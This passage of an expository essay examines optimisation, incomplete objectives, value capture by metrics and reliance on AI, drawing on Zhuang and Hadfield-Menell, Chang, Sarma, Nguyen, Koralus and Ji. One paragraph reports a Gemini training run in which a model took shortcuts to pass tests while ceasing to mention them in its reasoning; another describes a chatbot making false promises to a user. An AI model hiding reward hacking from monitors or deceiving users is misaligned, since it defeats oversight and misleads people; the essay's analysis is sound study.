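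Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two ways of limiting the harm. One is for the robot to keep every omitted feature exactly as it was, so any gain on its objective is a real gain. But this is hard when nobody has a list of the omitted features, and it can be too cautious. Freezing curiosity at 8 hours would have prevented the teacher's improvement from 4.24 to 4.47.

The other way is for people to keep changing the objective to whatever matters most at the moment. The school would reward tested skills up to 5 hours, then stop when it noticed that another hour on them was worth no more than an hour on curiosity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves matters at every step if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can respond. If the robot may waste resources, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

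People can only correct losses they see in time. Schmer-Galunder retells James Scott's history of German forestry, in which eighteenth-century foresters cleared the undergrowth and planted timber trees at regular intervals. Timber production rose, but the soil deteriorated and the trees became vulnerable to storms and disease. This damage took several generations to show, so foresters who reviewed the objective every year would have concluded for decades that the policy was working.

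### The gap in working systems

The teacher and the robot are models, and real systems may not diverge from their purpose in this way. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the site's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 American users. The researchers compared these with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed, and had the users judge all of the tweets in random order.

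The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the judgements vary), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. When Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, they rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the recent ones overall, by 0.06, but rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the ranking increased what the company measured while showing people political tweets that they said they wanted less.

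These differences are modest, and engagement was a reasonable guide to people's tastes overall. The volunteers were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole. The audit covered a single period, on a site that has since changed its ranking, and did not measure lasting effects. Experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking on hostility between partisans.

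Milli and colleagues then tried a different objective, picking the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see from the twenty or so the user had judged. Anger and hostility fell, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common as before. A further version broke ties between tweets that a user wanted equally by choosing the one less hostile to opponents. This greatly reduced such attacks without showing people more of their own side. The researchers made this change because they thought a feed should do more than give readers what they ask for. That is a political judgement, which somebody has to make and defend, and it could not have been derived from the survey answers.

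In a training accident at Google, a measure failed faster. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to learn, for example, whether a model solved a programming problem or merely found a way to pass the test. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while solutions that showed signs of a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

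This was a small run that did not contribute to any product. In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty is probably why the penalised model stopped mentioning them. That model might have taken more shortcuts even without the penalty. Still, anyone who monitored it by reading its reasoning would have thought it was improving. The reasoning had been informative because training did not depend on it. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and other organisations could take the same precaution. A school, for example, could survey its pupils' curiosity every year and never link the results to anyone's pay.

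### Values that do not fit on one scale

The problems described so far arise when someone leaves part of the true value out of the goal or misstates it. A deeper objection is that there may be no complete formula for what people value. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, has developed this objection through her work on hard choices.

Even if the nurse does stop to think about whether to stay on the ward or become a manager, she may find neither job better. If a single number $v$ measured the value of each job to her, then $v(\text{ward}) = v(\text{manager})$. If the hospital then added £500 a year to the manager's salary, that job would be slightly better than before, so its number would exceed the ward's and she should take it. But she may reasonably still find neither job better. In that case, the two jobs were never equal in value, and no single number can represent how she values each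 one.

Chang calls such options "on a par". The nurse can compare them and say that both are much better than a job she would hate, but neither is better than the other and they are not equal. On Chang's view, she can then commit herself to one of them, and the commitment gives her a reason she did not have before. This matters for autonomy because an assistant that scored both careers would nearly always put one slightly ahead. If it recommended that one, the nurse might never learn that the choice was open and that she could have settled it herself.

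One reply is that one job may really suit the nurse better, but she cannot tell which. But if her ignorance left the jobs exactly equal on balance, the £500 should still make her prefer management. It fails to do so only if her estimates are too rough for £500 to make a difference. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think that "better" is vague in such cases, as "bald" is. On either view, an assistant that scores careers to three decimal places is more precise than the nurse's values allow.

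Mathematicians can represent choices like hers by using several scales at once and counting one option as better only if it scores higher on all of them. The ward ranks higher on a scale that emphasises patients, management ranks higher on one that emphasises pay and hours, and the £500 changes neither result. So it may still be possible to write down values that do not fit on one scale, but not as a single quantity to maximise, because somebody has to choose when the scales rank the options differently.

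Schmer-Galunder doubts that even this would capture what people value. Drawing on Martha Nussbaum, she argues that some goods differ in kind, so that nobody could replace a treasured friend with another person who served the same function. Some depend on their timing, as when a gift that the recipient repays at once becomes a transaction. She also objects that optimisation treats more as always better, whereas courage, as Aristotle thought, is the right amount of boldness for the occasion. An objective can still peak at the right amount, as a thermostat's does at 20 degrees, but it is hard to say what the right amount of boldness is for a particular person on a particular day.

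Her better argument is that values have to stay open to revision. People find out what they care about partly by living with earlier answers, and a fixed objective cannot include what they have yet to learn. A maternity ward writing down its goals in 1955 would probably have listed safety and good order but not the father's presence at the birth, since most hospitals then kept fathers out. Schmer-Galunder adds, following Nguyen, that people who work towards a metric may stop asking what they care about, which is the danger of value capture.

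She accepts optimisation for route planning and logistics. Her argument is also weaker against objectives that people revise, as X and Meta have revised theirs. The maternity ward could have added a new goal in 1975, but it needed someone who had the authority to change the list of goals and would listen to parents.

### Can an optimiser respond to a norm?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, tries to prove that optimisers cannot be bound by values at all, which would make improving the list pointless. Sarma first distinguishes rules from norms. A rule forbids acts listed in advance, while a norm such as "assert only what you have evidence for" also covers cases that nobody foresaw. Sarma's example is a 2023 New York lawsuit in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said yes.

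According to Sarma, a system responds to norms only if it can treat some acts as forbidden whatever their benefits and can stop when it is about to commit one. The signal that stops it must work independently of its ordinary weighing of options, much as pain makes people pull their hand off a hot stove before they have thought about it. An optimiser meets neither condition, because it combines all considerations into one score and picks the option that scores highest. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the optimiser will give an inaccurate answer when doing so gains 101 points of user satisfaction. A larger penalty for inaccuracy only raises the number of points needed to outweigh it.

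This is true of systems that add everything up, but optimisation does not have to work that way. A constraint excludes an action however well it scores. A designer can also rank goals in strict order, so that the system compares satisfaction only when two answers are equally honest. Sarma replies that a designer who decides how much honesty is enough has set the point at which it can be traded for other goals. That criticism is fair where honesty comes in degrees, but it does not apply to a condition that an answer either meets or fails.

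Sarma also objects that a filter controls the system from outside, and that no finite list of constraints adds up to a norm. The second objection is more convincing. To enforce "assert only what you have evidence for", engineers need a test of whether the evidence is good enough, and any such test is another proxy. A system optimised to score well will tend to produce answers that pass the test, whether or not they follow the norm. Google's model did something similar when it kept the shortcuts and dropped the words.

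An obvious objection to the whole argument is that humans optimise too. People pursue money, status and exam results, and evolution shaped their brains by selecting for reproductive success. If optimising rules out responding to norms, then people cannot respond to them either. Sarma answers that behaving like an optimiser is different from being one through and through. Evolution selected for fitness, but the brains it produced follow their own logic and can override a craving. An executive who chases profits still has the capacity to stop at a moral line, even when he fails to use it. Sarma maintains that in a language model, by contrast, maximising an objective determines every step.

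But the answer about evolution seems to apply to language models too. Training selects a network by its reward, much as evolution selects animals by their fitness. After training, the network does not have to calculate any reward. It computes probabilities for the next word, and in normal use the system often picks a word at random according to those probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one. The network might therefore contain mechanisms that don't work by maximising reward, including one that stops a harmful task.

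Researchers can investigate whether a particular model has such a mechanism and how well it holds. Sarma cites jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it normally refuses, as evidence that these refusals are only strong preferences that can be outweighed. Jailbreaks show that refusals are often fragile, but people also get talked out of their scruples. Sarma also holds that outside observation can prove the absence of the required alarm but never its presence, even in a human being. By that standard, good conduct could never count in a model's favour, so the claim that models lack the alarm has to rest on the account of how they work, which is doubtful.

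Sarma advises that a qualified person should check any important output and take responsibility for it. This advice does not depend on the impossibility proof. A court can fine the lawyers who filed the invented cases, but it has no comparable way to hold ChatGPT to account.

### Replies on behalf of optimisation

Defenders of optimisation can appeal to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person can rank any two options, her rankings are never circular, and her choices between gambles meet two further conditions of consistency, then she chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function $u$. On this view, consistent people are already maximising something, and writing it down only makes it explicit.

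However, the theorem derives the function from a person's choices, so it does not help an engineer who has to write the function before he knows what she would choose. The word "maximise" can also imply very little, because anyone maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever they do and 0 to everything else, however they behave. The theorem also assumes that a person can rank any two options, with ties only where the options are equal, and Chang denies this.

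Its defenders have an argument for that assumption too. Suppose the nurse has an offer of the manager's job with the extra £500. She swaps it for the ward job, then swaps the ward job for the manager's job without the £500, because in each case she thinks neither job is better. Each swap seemed acceptable, but together they lose her £500 a year. The risk is real, but she can avoid it without giving each option a numerical value, by remembering what she has turned down and refusing anything plainly worse than that.

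A more practical reply is that a system can satisfice instead of maximising, meaning that it accepts the first option that is good enough. The term comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. If the school asks for a score of 2.24, the teacher can stop at 5 hours, which happens to be the best division. If it asks for 3.00, she needs 9 hours, and the value falls to 4.00, below the 4.24 she achieved before there was any target. Satisficing works well when the person who sets the threshold already has a good idea of what matters besides the score.

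Constraints have a similar weakness, but they can protect time or money for a neglected value even when nobody can measure it. The school cannot measure curiosity, for example, but it can reserve 5 hours a week for lessons that no test will cover. A determined teacher could still use those hours to drill for the test, so somebody would have to visit the classroom occasionally.

The most ambitious reply is to build systems that always keep some uncertainty about their own objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Peter Eckersley, who argued for this in 2018. Suppose an assistant estimates a 70% chance that its user would gain 10 from a plan and a 30% chance that she would lose 15. Acting immediately has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 15 = 2.5$. If the assistant asks first, and she approves the plan only when it is good for her, the expected value is $0.7 \times 10 = 7$.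 An assistant that was certain of her wishes would gain nothing by asking. Uncertainty therefore gives the system a reason to consult the user and to let her stop it.

That reason depends on how good her answers are. If she approves whatever the assistant proposes, asking her is no better than acting at once. An agent that carries out thousands of small tasks also cannot ask about each one, so someone has to decide which ones it should ask about.

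The calculation also assumes that the user already has a preference for the assistant to discover. Chang's account of hard choices suggests that sometimes no such preference exists yet. When the nurse is choosing between the ward and management, data about her past choices may not contain the answer, because she has not yet made up her mind. The assistant should still ask her, and it should tell her that its scores do not settle the choice.

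## How do measured goals change what people care about?

An incomplete objective can cause harm when a system pursues it, and it can also change people if they begin to want whatever the system measures. A nurse who hasn't decided between ward work and management is especially susceptible, because she could let a pay scale or a ranking of careers settle the question instead of working out her own answer.

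### A holiday with two Fitbits

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) begins with a relative of Nguyen's who went on a long European holiday with two old friends. She was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners, but her friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of the day's step target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. Their Fitbits counted steps, and they had no similar device for measuring art or friendship.

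His definition of value capture has three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

John and Shelley presumably wanted to be healthy and to enjoy their friends' company, and neither wish has a precise definition. The Fitbit measured one small part of health exactly and displayed it as a score. They met the third condition when they let the score determine how they spent their evenings.

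A person can take a value from someone else, or aim at a number, without value capture. A friend taught Nguyen to love jazz, and he then found his own things to love in it. Or suppose a man wants to feel less stiff and clumsy after years at a laptop. That goal is hard to act on, so he aims at a step count, and after a few months he asks himself whether he feels any better. As long as he would change or drop the target if he didn't, he is still guided by his own idea of health. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy.

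People can lose that control in two ways. In wholesale capture, their stated values change, as when someone who chose a career for the joy of it now says only the money matters. In application capture, their stated values stay the same, but they use the metric to decide what those values require. A scholar may still say he cares about truth and understanding, but judge his articles by their citations and write more of whatever was cited often. Controlled use can turn into application capture. Nguyen has heard from many people who started wearing a Fitbit for their health and realised years later that they had forgotten about health.

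Application capture is hard to detect. The captured scholar and a colleague who treats citations as a rough guide would give the same answers to a questionnaire about their values. Their choices differ only when citation counts conflict with those values, for instance when deciding whether to write an important paper that few people will cite. Capture can also happen where Goodhart's law does not apply, since a step counter can remain accurate while its owner forgets why he wanted to walk.

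### Law schools and nations on a list

Nguyen relies on sociologists and anthropologists for evidence that capture happens, above all on *Engines of Anxiety*, Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's study of the *US News and World Report* law school rankings. According to Nguyen, they found that American law schools once pursued different missions. Some trained academics, others trained corporate lawyers, and others served poor communities nearby. Applicants read about these missions, visited the schools and talked to people, which made them think about what they wanted from the law.

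Espeland and Sauder then studied what applicants wrote in online discussions after the rankings appeared. For most of them, the ranking was the main factor in choosing a school. A majority seemed to assume that the goal was to get into the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one.

The schools changed as well. The formula mainly rewarded incoming students' grades and test scores and graduates' employment rate. A school that put its effort into local minority students therefore fell in the rankings, and then lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their distinctive missions. Nguyen thinks the students' own values changed, but he does not count the schools as a clear case of capture, since the administrators may have kept their values and given in to pressure.

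But employers read the rankings too, so a student who aims for the top of the list may simply want a good job. Nguyen accepts that this explains some students' choices. He also gives an example with weaker incentives, the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life that the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied. According to Nguyen's summary, the committee behind the index published it with a long report on the many dimensions of a good life and warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and competed for rank, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. This is better evidence, but a minister may still chase a higher rank to avoid bad press, without changing her mind about what makes a life good.

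Qualitative studies like these are good at showing how a change unfolded and what reasons people gave for it, and they reveal things that nobody would have thought to ask about in a survey. They are less able to show how common capture is, because people who discuss law schools online probably care more about rankings than those who don't. They also cannot show what the same students would have wanted if US News had never ranked law schools. Nguyen's remark that the empirical work finds robust capture to be "quite common" is therefore stronger than this evidence supports.

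A natural experiment avoids one of these problems. The economists Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith found in 2013 that when US News printed American colleges in order of rank, a college that rose by one place received about 1% more applications. When the magazine listed colleges alphabetically and left readers to work out the order from the data, a better rank made no difference. So the printed order itself affected where people applied, separately from the information behind it. But applicants may have used the order only as a shortcut to something else they wanted.

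### What is wrong with values off the rack

People buy Fitbits because they want the push, so Nguyen cannot object that capture is forced on anyone. An early version of his paper argued that capture violates autonomy. He gave up that version after reading feminist philosophers who stress how much even the most independent people owe their values to others, and he remains undecided whether a better one is possible. The argument he published is about fit:

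1. People's lives go better when their values suit their temperament, circumstances and community.
2. They find such values by living with one for a while and adjusting it. Interest and delight are signs of a good fit, while boredom and dread are signs of a bad one.
3. Institutions design metrics for a different purpose, which is to compare cases and pass information between people who share little background.
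4. A metric can do that job only if it is the same for everyone, so nobody can adjust it to suit herself.
5. Therefore someone who adopts a metric as it stands gives up the adjusting and will probably end up with values that fit her worse, even if she adopted it freely.

The second premise comes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, and Nguyen illustrates it with his own climbing. Climbers grade routes by difficulty, and his goal at first was to climb harder ones. After about five years he stopped improving, and he felt dread on his climbing days. He then chose moderate routes, tried to climb them as elegantly as he could, and enjoyed himself again. If he had ignored the dread because the grades were clear, he would have kept a goal that no longer suited him.

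The third and fourth premises draw on *Trust in Numbers*, a 1995 history of quantification by Theodore Porter. One of its examples is the hide, an old English unit of land equal to the amount needed to support a family. Suppose a hide was 40 acres in a river valley and 200 in dry hills. If a king gives one soldier 100 acres in the valley and another 100 acres in the hills, the first has enough land for two and a half families and the second has enough for half a family. Giving each soldier a hide would be fairer, but only local people know how large a hide is in their district, and a distant treasury cannot check what they say. Central administrations preferred the acre because it is the same everywhere, although it doesn't measure what matters most to the soldiers, which is whether the land can support a family.

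Nguyen argues that institutions can't fully solve this problem by designing better metrics, because some things people value vary too much from person to person. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, published as *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, he borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes. An Olympic athlete needs four years of peak performance from her knee, while someone else wants to walk without pain for the rest of his life. A single standard for a healthy knee will be wrong for at least one of them. The same measure can also be useful in one place and harmful in another. Health officials can see from a sudden jump in a nation's body mass index that something has happened, but the index is a poor goal for one person to live by.

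The weakness in Nguyen's argument is that people also misjudge what suits them. A child who took boredom as a sign of a bad fit might give up the piano a month before she would have begun to enjoy it. Nguyen partly accepts this. He learned from the climbing grades that movement could be beautiful, and he agrees with the philosopher Talbot Brewer that newcomers often need a blunt description of an activity before they can see what is good about it. His argument is therefore much stronger against keeping a metric for ever than against starting with one.

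### Why scores work in games

Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) asks why scores give people so much joy in games and so little at work. Part of the answer came from the board-game designer Reiner Knizia, who told him that the scoring system is his most important tool because it sets the players' desires. When the rules tell players to collect sheep, they start to want sheep. Nguyen long thought that institutional scores did harm because they were so explicit, but he rejected this explanation after noticing that scores in games are just as explicit.

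His eventual explanation begins with a distinction he learned from his teacher Barbara Herman. When friends meet to play cards, the goal is to win, but the purpose is to have fun, and someone who loses can still have a good evening. Players can adjust the goal to serve the purpose. They can ease off against a beginner, invent a house rule or put the game away, and nobody needs to compare their points with a stranger's. A firm compares its employees by their scores, so it can't let each of them invent house rules. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about the book, points out that a worker who ignores her performance targets loses her job, while a player can quit a game without losing anything. Mounk adds the example of people who turn a hobby into a living. A gamer who streams for money has to keep winning or lose his audience, and after a few years he may no longer enjoy playing.

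Law schools have found it hard to leave the US News rankings. Yale, long ranked first, stopped cooperating with the magazine in November 2022, and Harvard and many others followed. US News kept ranking them using public data, though it gave less weight to entrance grades and test scores.

This explains why workers feel trapped, but it doesn't explain the Fitbit holiday well. John and Shelley could have left their wristbands at the hotel without risking their jobs. An employee who despises her targets and meets them only to pay the rent is unfree, but her values haven't changed. Coming to love a score is a separate harm from being unable to escape it, and needs a different explanation.

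In the earlier paper, Nguyen explains why numbers appeal to people. Psychologists have found that people tend to believe what they can take in easily, and numbers are easy to take in. A number also relieves people of doubt about how well they are doing, and it makes their lives easier for others to understand. Nguyen took up yo-yoing while studying scoring systems and found that he could not explain its appeal at dinner parties, though the other guests would have understood at once if he had been trying to beat a record.

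Nguyen offers no general solution. *The Score* is subtitled *How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game*, but as Martin (2026) points out in *Book Review*, Nguyen says near the end that stopping is "incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here." He does have partial answers. For example, his students now design their own grading system, and he found that arguing about what grades are for taught them much of what he had wanted the course to teach.

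### The case for metrics

Many people adopt a metric because they don't trust their willpower. Someone who buys a language app for its points and levels wants to be captured, at least a little, and if she learns Spanish as a result, she has become better at achieving her own goals. Nguyen replies that people give something up in exchange for the benefits of capture, and that they see the benefits more clearly than the losses. He also thinks they can get the motivation without the capture if they occasionally ask whether the metric still helps them.

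Controlled use of a target can be hard to tell apart from obsession with it. In Science Friday's *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), a listener called Connor describes how he started hiking with his younger dog after his other dog died. He set a target of 300 miles for the year, kept a spreadsheet and became "absolutely obsessed with it". The hikes also gave him a new companion in the dog. Nguyen calls this an ideal case because the score improved Connor's experience and he kept his use of it under control. But control is supposed to prevent obsession. Whether Connor was in control depends on whether he would have stopped at 280 miles if the dog had gone lame, and a happy year doesn't show that. Targets probably motivate people partly because people don't reconsider them every morning. Reviewing them every few months would preserve most of that effect.

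A harder objection to meet is that countries cannot cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates together unless they count the same things in the same way. Nguyen agrees, and describes how the need for coordination simplifies even the values that a group sets for itself. In a lightly fictionalised example, humanities teachers at his university who wanted to defend their departments agreed to ask for 5% more posts and, over the long term, a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would also have liked to ask for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but the teachers had no way of tracking either over the years. He calls this simplification "value swamping" and thinks that any large group will face it.

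His remedy is "value federalism", modelled on countries that make some laws nationally and others locally. People would share one measure for emissions and vaccinations but leave fitness, music and family life to individuals and small communities. That seems right for the clear cases. Schools and hospitals are harder, because they serve particular people but spend public money, and taxpayers will want some way to compare them.

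Mounk says the price system can coordinate people without requiring them to want the same things. One customer buys a cheap croissant because she is on a budget, another pays ten times as much for a slightly better one, and both bakeries survive. Nguyen concedes that prices allow for more variety than most metrics, but he thinks they too miss values that few people share. His wife's grandfather built secret rooms and folding bookcases into his house and kept an elaborate food garden. When the family sold the house, the buyers, who planned to resell it, tore all this out and laid concrete and grass, because oddities would not appeal to the market.

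The best defence of metrics is that they protect people from favouritism. In Porter's history, officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust their judgement, because a fixed procedure leaves less room for partiality. Voting laws likewise use the age of 18 as a proxy for maturity, because two officials would disagree about who is mature but can agree on a date of birth. Mounk applies the point to the SAT, the American university admissions test. He says studies find it somewhat biased against some groups, but far less so than personal statements, which wealthy parents can pay a tutor to improve and an AI model can now write.

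Nguyen largely accepts this. He says a blunt figure, such as a staff that is only 5% women, may be needed to end the argument when an employer denies that it discriminates. He adds that outsiders find it hard to distinguish bias from expertise. For years he believed that fans of hard bop jazz were pretending to like noise, until he learned to hear what they heard. If he had been auditing a jazz festival then, he might have cut its grant. He also describes how New York's police began to publish figures on arrests and closed cases. The figures exposed corruption at first, but then officers learned to discourage people from reporting crimes, and to write speeding tickets, which open and close a case at once. He admits that he learned this from *The Wire*, a television drama set in Baltimore, so it serves better as an illustration than as evidence.

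Fairness and capture are separate issues, and a university could in principle admit students by test scores without anyone living for those scores. In practice, a teenager who needs a high score must organise several years of her life around it, and the habits she forms may outlast the exam. This is a drawback of fair tests, but it does not show that an interview with a professor who prefers people like himself would be better.

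### Scores that follow a person, and machines that read prose

AI makes it easier to score things that used to need a human judge. A call-centre supervisor could once listen to only a few calls a week, but a language model can grade every call and show the worker her score as she hangs up. She sees a score forty times a day, while a law school applicant looks up rankings a few times in her life, so the worker has little time between scores to ask whether they still measure good service.

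An AI system can also set each person a different target and revise it daily, which raises a difficulty for Nguyen's complaint that metrics are off the rack. Suppose an assistant had noticed his dread at the foot of the cliff and suggested that he try for elegance instead. He would have received a value that fit him well without working it out for himself. If the only trouble with capture is bad fit, he could not object. He would need the argument about autonomy, on which he is undecided, that taking part in forming one's own values matters in itself. He could reply that a device records heart rate and hours on the rock more easily than delight. But a conversational assistant can ask about delight, and much then depends on whether the climber thinks about the question or just accepts the next suggestion.

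Nguyen's own remarks on AI concentrate on the data. He told Science Friday about a conference six or seven years earlier, where engineers were building early systems to make art. He asked how they defined good art, and they said they were using hours of engagement from Netflix. He objected that this was optimising for addiction. They invited him to show them a large database with a better measure, and he doubted there would ever be one. *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’* (2026), from his university's One-U Responsible AI Initiative, makes a similar point about software that predicts which students will succeed. If it optimises for graduation, it will miss growth in students' curiosity and sense of community. The gaps in such data are systematic. Nguyen's *The Limits of Data* (2024) points out that planners can easily show how a new overpass will speed up traffic, but not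 how it will spoil a view or divide a neighbourhood.

Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues think language models could relieve this pressure to simplify (*Meaning Is Not A Metric*, 2025). They contrast thin descriptions, such as a hospital's average length of stay, with thick ones, which record in words what something means to the people involved. Until recently only people could write and interpret thick descriptions, so large institutions relied on thin ones. If a model can read thousands of patients' accounts of what they hope to do again, a hospital does not have to reduce recovery to one scale. That would weaken Nguyen's fourth premise, because an institution could learn from many people without making them all use the same measure. In *Games & Metrics*, his notes to a conversation with Nguyen, Garfield wonders whether AI will make metrics fully dominant or offer a way out by translating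 between people's perspectives.

But institutions often simplify because they have to choose. A university with 5,000 applicants and 50 places has to rank them, however well it understands each one. Mounk gives an example from American graduate admissions. Professors write long letters about each candidate, but in the last line they say whether they recommend her, recommend her "strongly" or recommend her "enthusiastically". Readers treat that wording as a grade, which turns a thick description back into a scale of about five points. A model that read the letters and returned a shortlist would do the same thing, but nobody could see it happen.

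Language models should therefore help most where nobody has to be ranked, as when a teacher comments on an essay or a council asks residents about the overpass. Someone still has to check the model's interpretation. Kommers and colleagues list preserving context and keeping rival interpretations open among the unsolved problems, and *Uses and Misuses of Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* argues that researchers lack a framework for evaluating such analysis. Where an institution has to rank people, replacing a crude number with a model's interpretation could deprive them of some of the protection that Porter's officials wanted. An applicant who thinks her exam mark is wrong can ask for the paper to be re-marked, but if a model rates her essay as lacking curiosity, she first has to find out what counted as curiosity.

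## Does relying on AI weaken people's own judgement?

While a score can change what people want, an assistant may leave their wishes unchanged but make their decisions for them. People who rely on one often enough could lose the skill or the will to decide for themselves. Philosophers raised this worry before there was much evidence, and researchers have since tested parts of it in experiments, with mixed results.

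### Up the chain of judgement

Koralus thinks that people could arrive at "autocomplete for life" by a series of sensible steps. His argument, in the University of Oxford's *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI Keynote Lecture*, goes roughly like this:

1. People need AI to stay competitive and to feel effective, so refusing it is costly.
2. They gain more from it the higher they place it in their chain of judgement. Stating a broad goal often works better than dictating each step, and it seems obviously useful to ask for ideas about what else to consider.
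3. At no point on the way up does a person's judgement clearly stop being hers.
4. Someone who keeps taking the next gain can therefore end up with aims and verdicts that she never formed.

The nurse's assistant moved up in this way, from drafting her applications to planning her career.

The third step doesn't show that everyone will end up delegating every decision. People can stop in time without an exact boundary, just as they get home before dark though no exact minute separates evening from night. The nurse could have let the assistant write every letter and kept the last decision for herself. Hospital directors delegate most of the work below them, and some judge better because this gives them time to think about what the hospital is for. Koralus gives no evidence on how often people fail to stop.

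Koralus argued in 2025 against trying to solve this problem with AI assistants that nudge people, which means steering them gently towards whatever makes their lives better while leaving every option open. A firm nudges its staff, for example, when it enrols them in a pension unless they opt out. That nudge affects one workforce, but an AI system could nudge a whole society in the same direction without people noticing. People find out what is true and worthwhile partly by trying different things and comparing the results, and they would then have less to compare.

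He would prefer an assistant that inquires with its user, raising questions and objections, so that when she changes her mind, it is for reasons she has considered. But he admits that a sophist also asks good questions, and that a philosopher differs only in aiming to find the truth. His remedy is therefore hard to check, because a user can see an assistant's questions but not the aim behind them.

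### Learning what to want

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) uses three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit to discuss choices that shape a whole life. A person *opts* when she faces a large, often irreversible choice and makes it her own, aware of the life she is giving up. She *drifts* when small steps commit her to a new life before she realises it. She *converts* when an outside force gives her new values and leaves her no real choice. Ji worries that AI can make drifting and converting feel like opting.

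The argument also draws on L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience and Agnes Callard's on aspiration:

1. Some choices change the person who makes them. Someone deciding whether to have a child, in Paul's best-known example, can't know in advance what parenthood will be like or what she will care about afterwards.
2. She therefore can't settle the matter by consulting the values she has now.
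3. People can still approach such choices rationally through what Callard calls aspiration, which means working towards a value that one grasps only partly at first. A student might take a music class because she hopes to learn to love classical music.
4. Aspiration is slow. It involves experiments, mistakes, disappointment and second thoughts.
5. An assistant can turn a half-formed wish into a plan at once, and its rankings and probabilities make the future look more settled than it is.
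6. Someone who follows the plan may therefore commit herself before she has found out whether she wants what it leads to.

The fifth step is right that prediction has a limit. A system might correctly estimate the nurse's chance of promotion, but she can't learn from that estimate whether she will be glad she became a manager.

Ji's two opening cases support the argument less well. In the first, a chatbot praised the poems of a security guard in Guangdong, promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and named a place to sign it. When no agent came, he printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. The harm came from false promises, which a human swindler could also have made. In the second, a student chooses computer science because AI has made the subject look valuable, just as AI is reducing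 the simple programming work that graduates used to start with. She has misjudged a changing job market, as students of other subjects did before her.

People also drifted into careers long before they could ask an assistant, often because a parent or teacher suggested it. Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable but objects that AI compresses many slow influences into one fast one. Ji offers no data showing that assistants do this. An assistant could equally suggest that the nurse spend a week shadowing a ward manager, which would help her aspire. Ji is especially concerned about people with few trusted advisers, who may base their idea of the future mainly on a single recommendation. These people have the most to lose from bad guidance, but they may also benefit most from an assistant's help because they have so little other advice.

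Ji's first remedy, "existential honesty", would have the assistant tell the nurse what its prediction does not settle and what it has assumed about success. This would take little effort. Another remedy is to make institutions keep alternatives open, so that a nurse who regrets the move can return to the ward without starting again.

### Aids that people have always used

A common reply is that people have always used things outside their heads to think. In Plato's telling, Socrates feared that writing would weaken memory, but few people today would give up writing for a better memory. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to know. They argued that his notebook serves as his memory so well that it is part of his mind. If they are right, taking away the notebook would diminish him.

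The Council on AI Ethics, a group of nineteen thinkers convened by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, is wary of AI, but its founding document includes a good example of AI strengthening someone's abilities. *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), which Boyd wrote for the Council, describes Hannah Alice Simon, a blind undergraduate. ChatGPT writes mathematics exercises for her in a format her screen reader can handle, which let her succeed in courses she had found impenetrable. Another app describes her surroundings aloud. She can now do more, and she has also learned some mathematics.

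The man's notebook held things he had already accepted, while an AI assistant produces judgements that its user has never considered. The notebook is therefore a poor model for asking an assistant which career to choose. This difference isn't a reason to reject all reliance on AI, because people also accept new judgements from doctors and lawyers.

Boyd asks which kinds of thinking matter only for their results and which matter for the thinking itself. Suppose a busy pastor lets AI write his sermon. The congregation hears a well-structured text full of learned quotations. But preparing a sermon also makes a pastor reflect on his own experience and on his listeners, and over the years this forms him as much as them. Borgmann made a similar point about wood stoves, though here the practice at risk is thinking. The Council starts from people's unease about such cases but concedes that gut reactions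 may "provoke more than they prove". That concession is fair, because Socrates was uneasy about writing too, and unease alone doesn't show that a practice is harmful.

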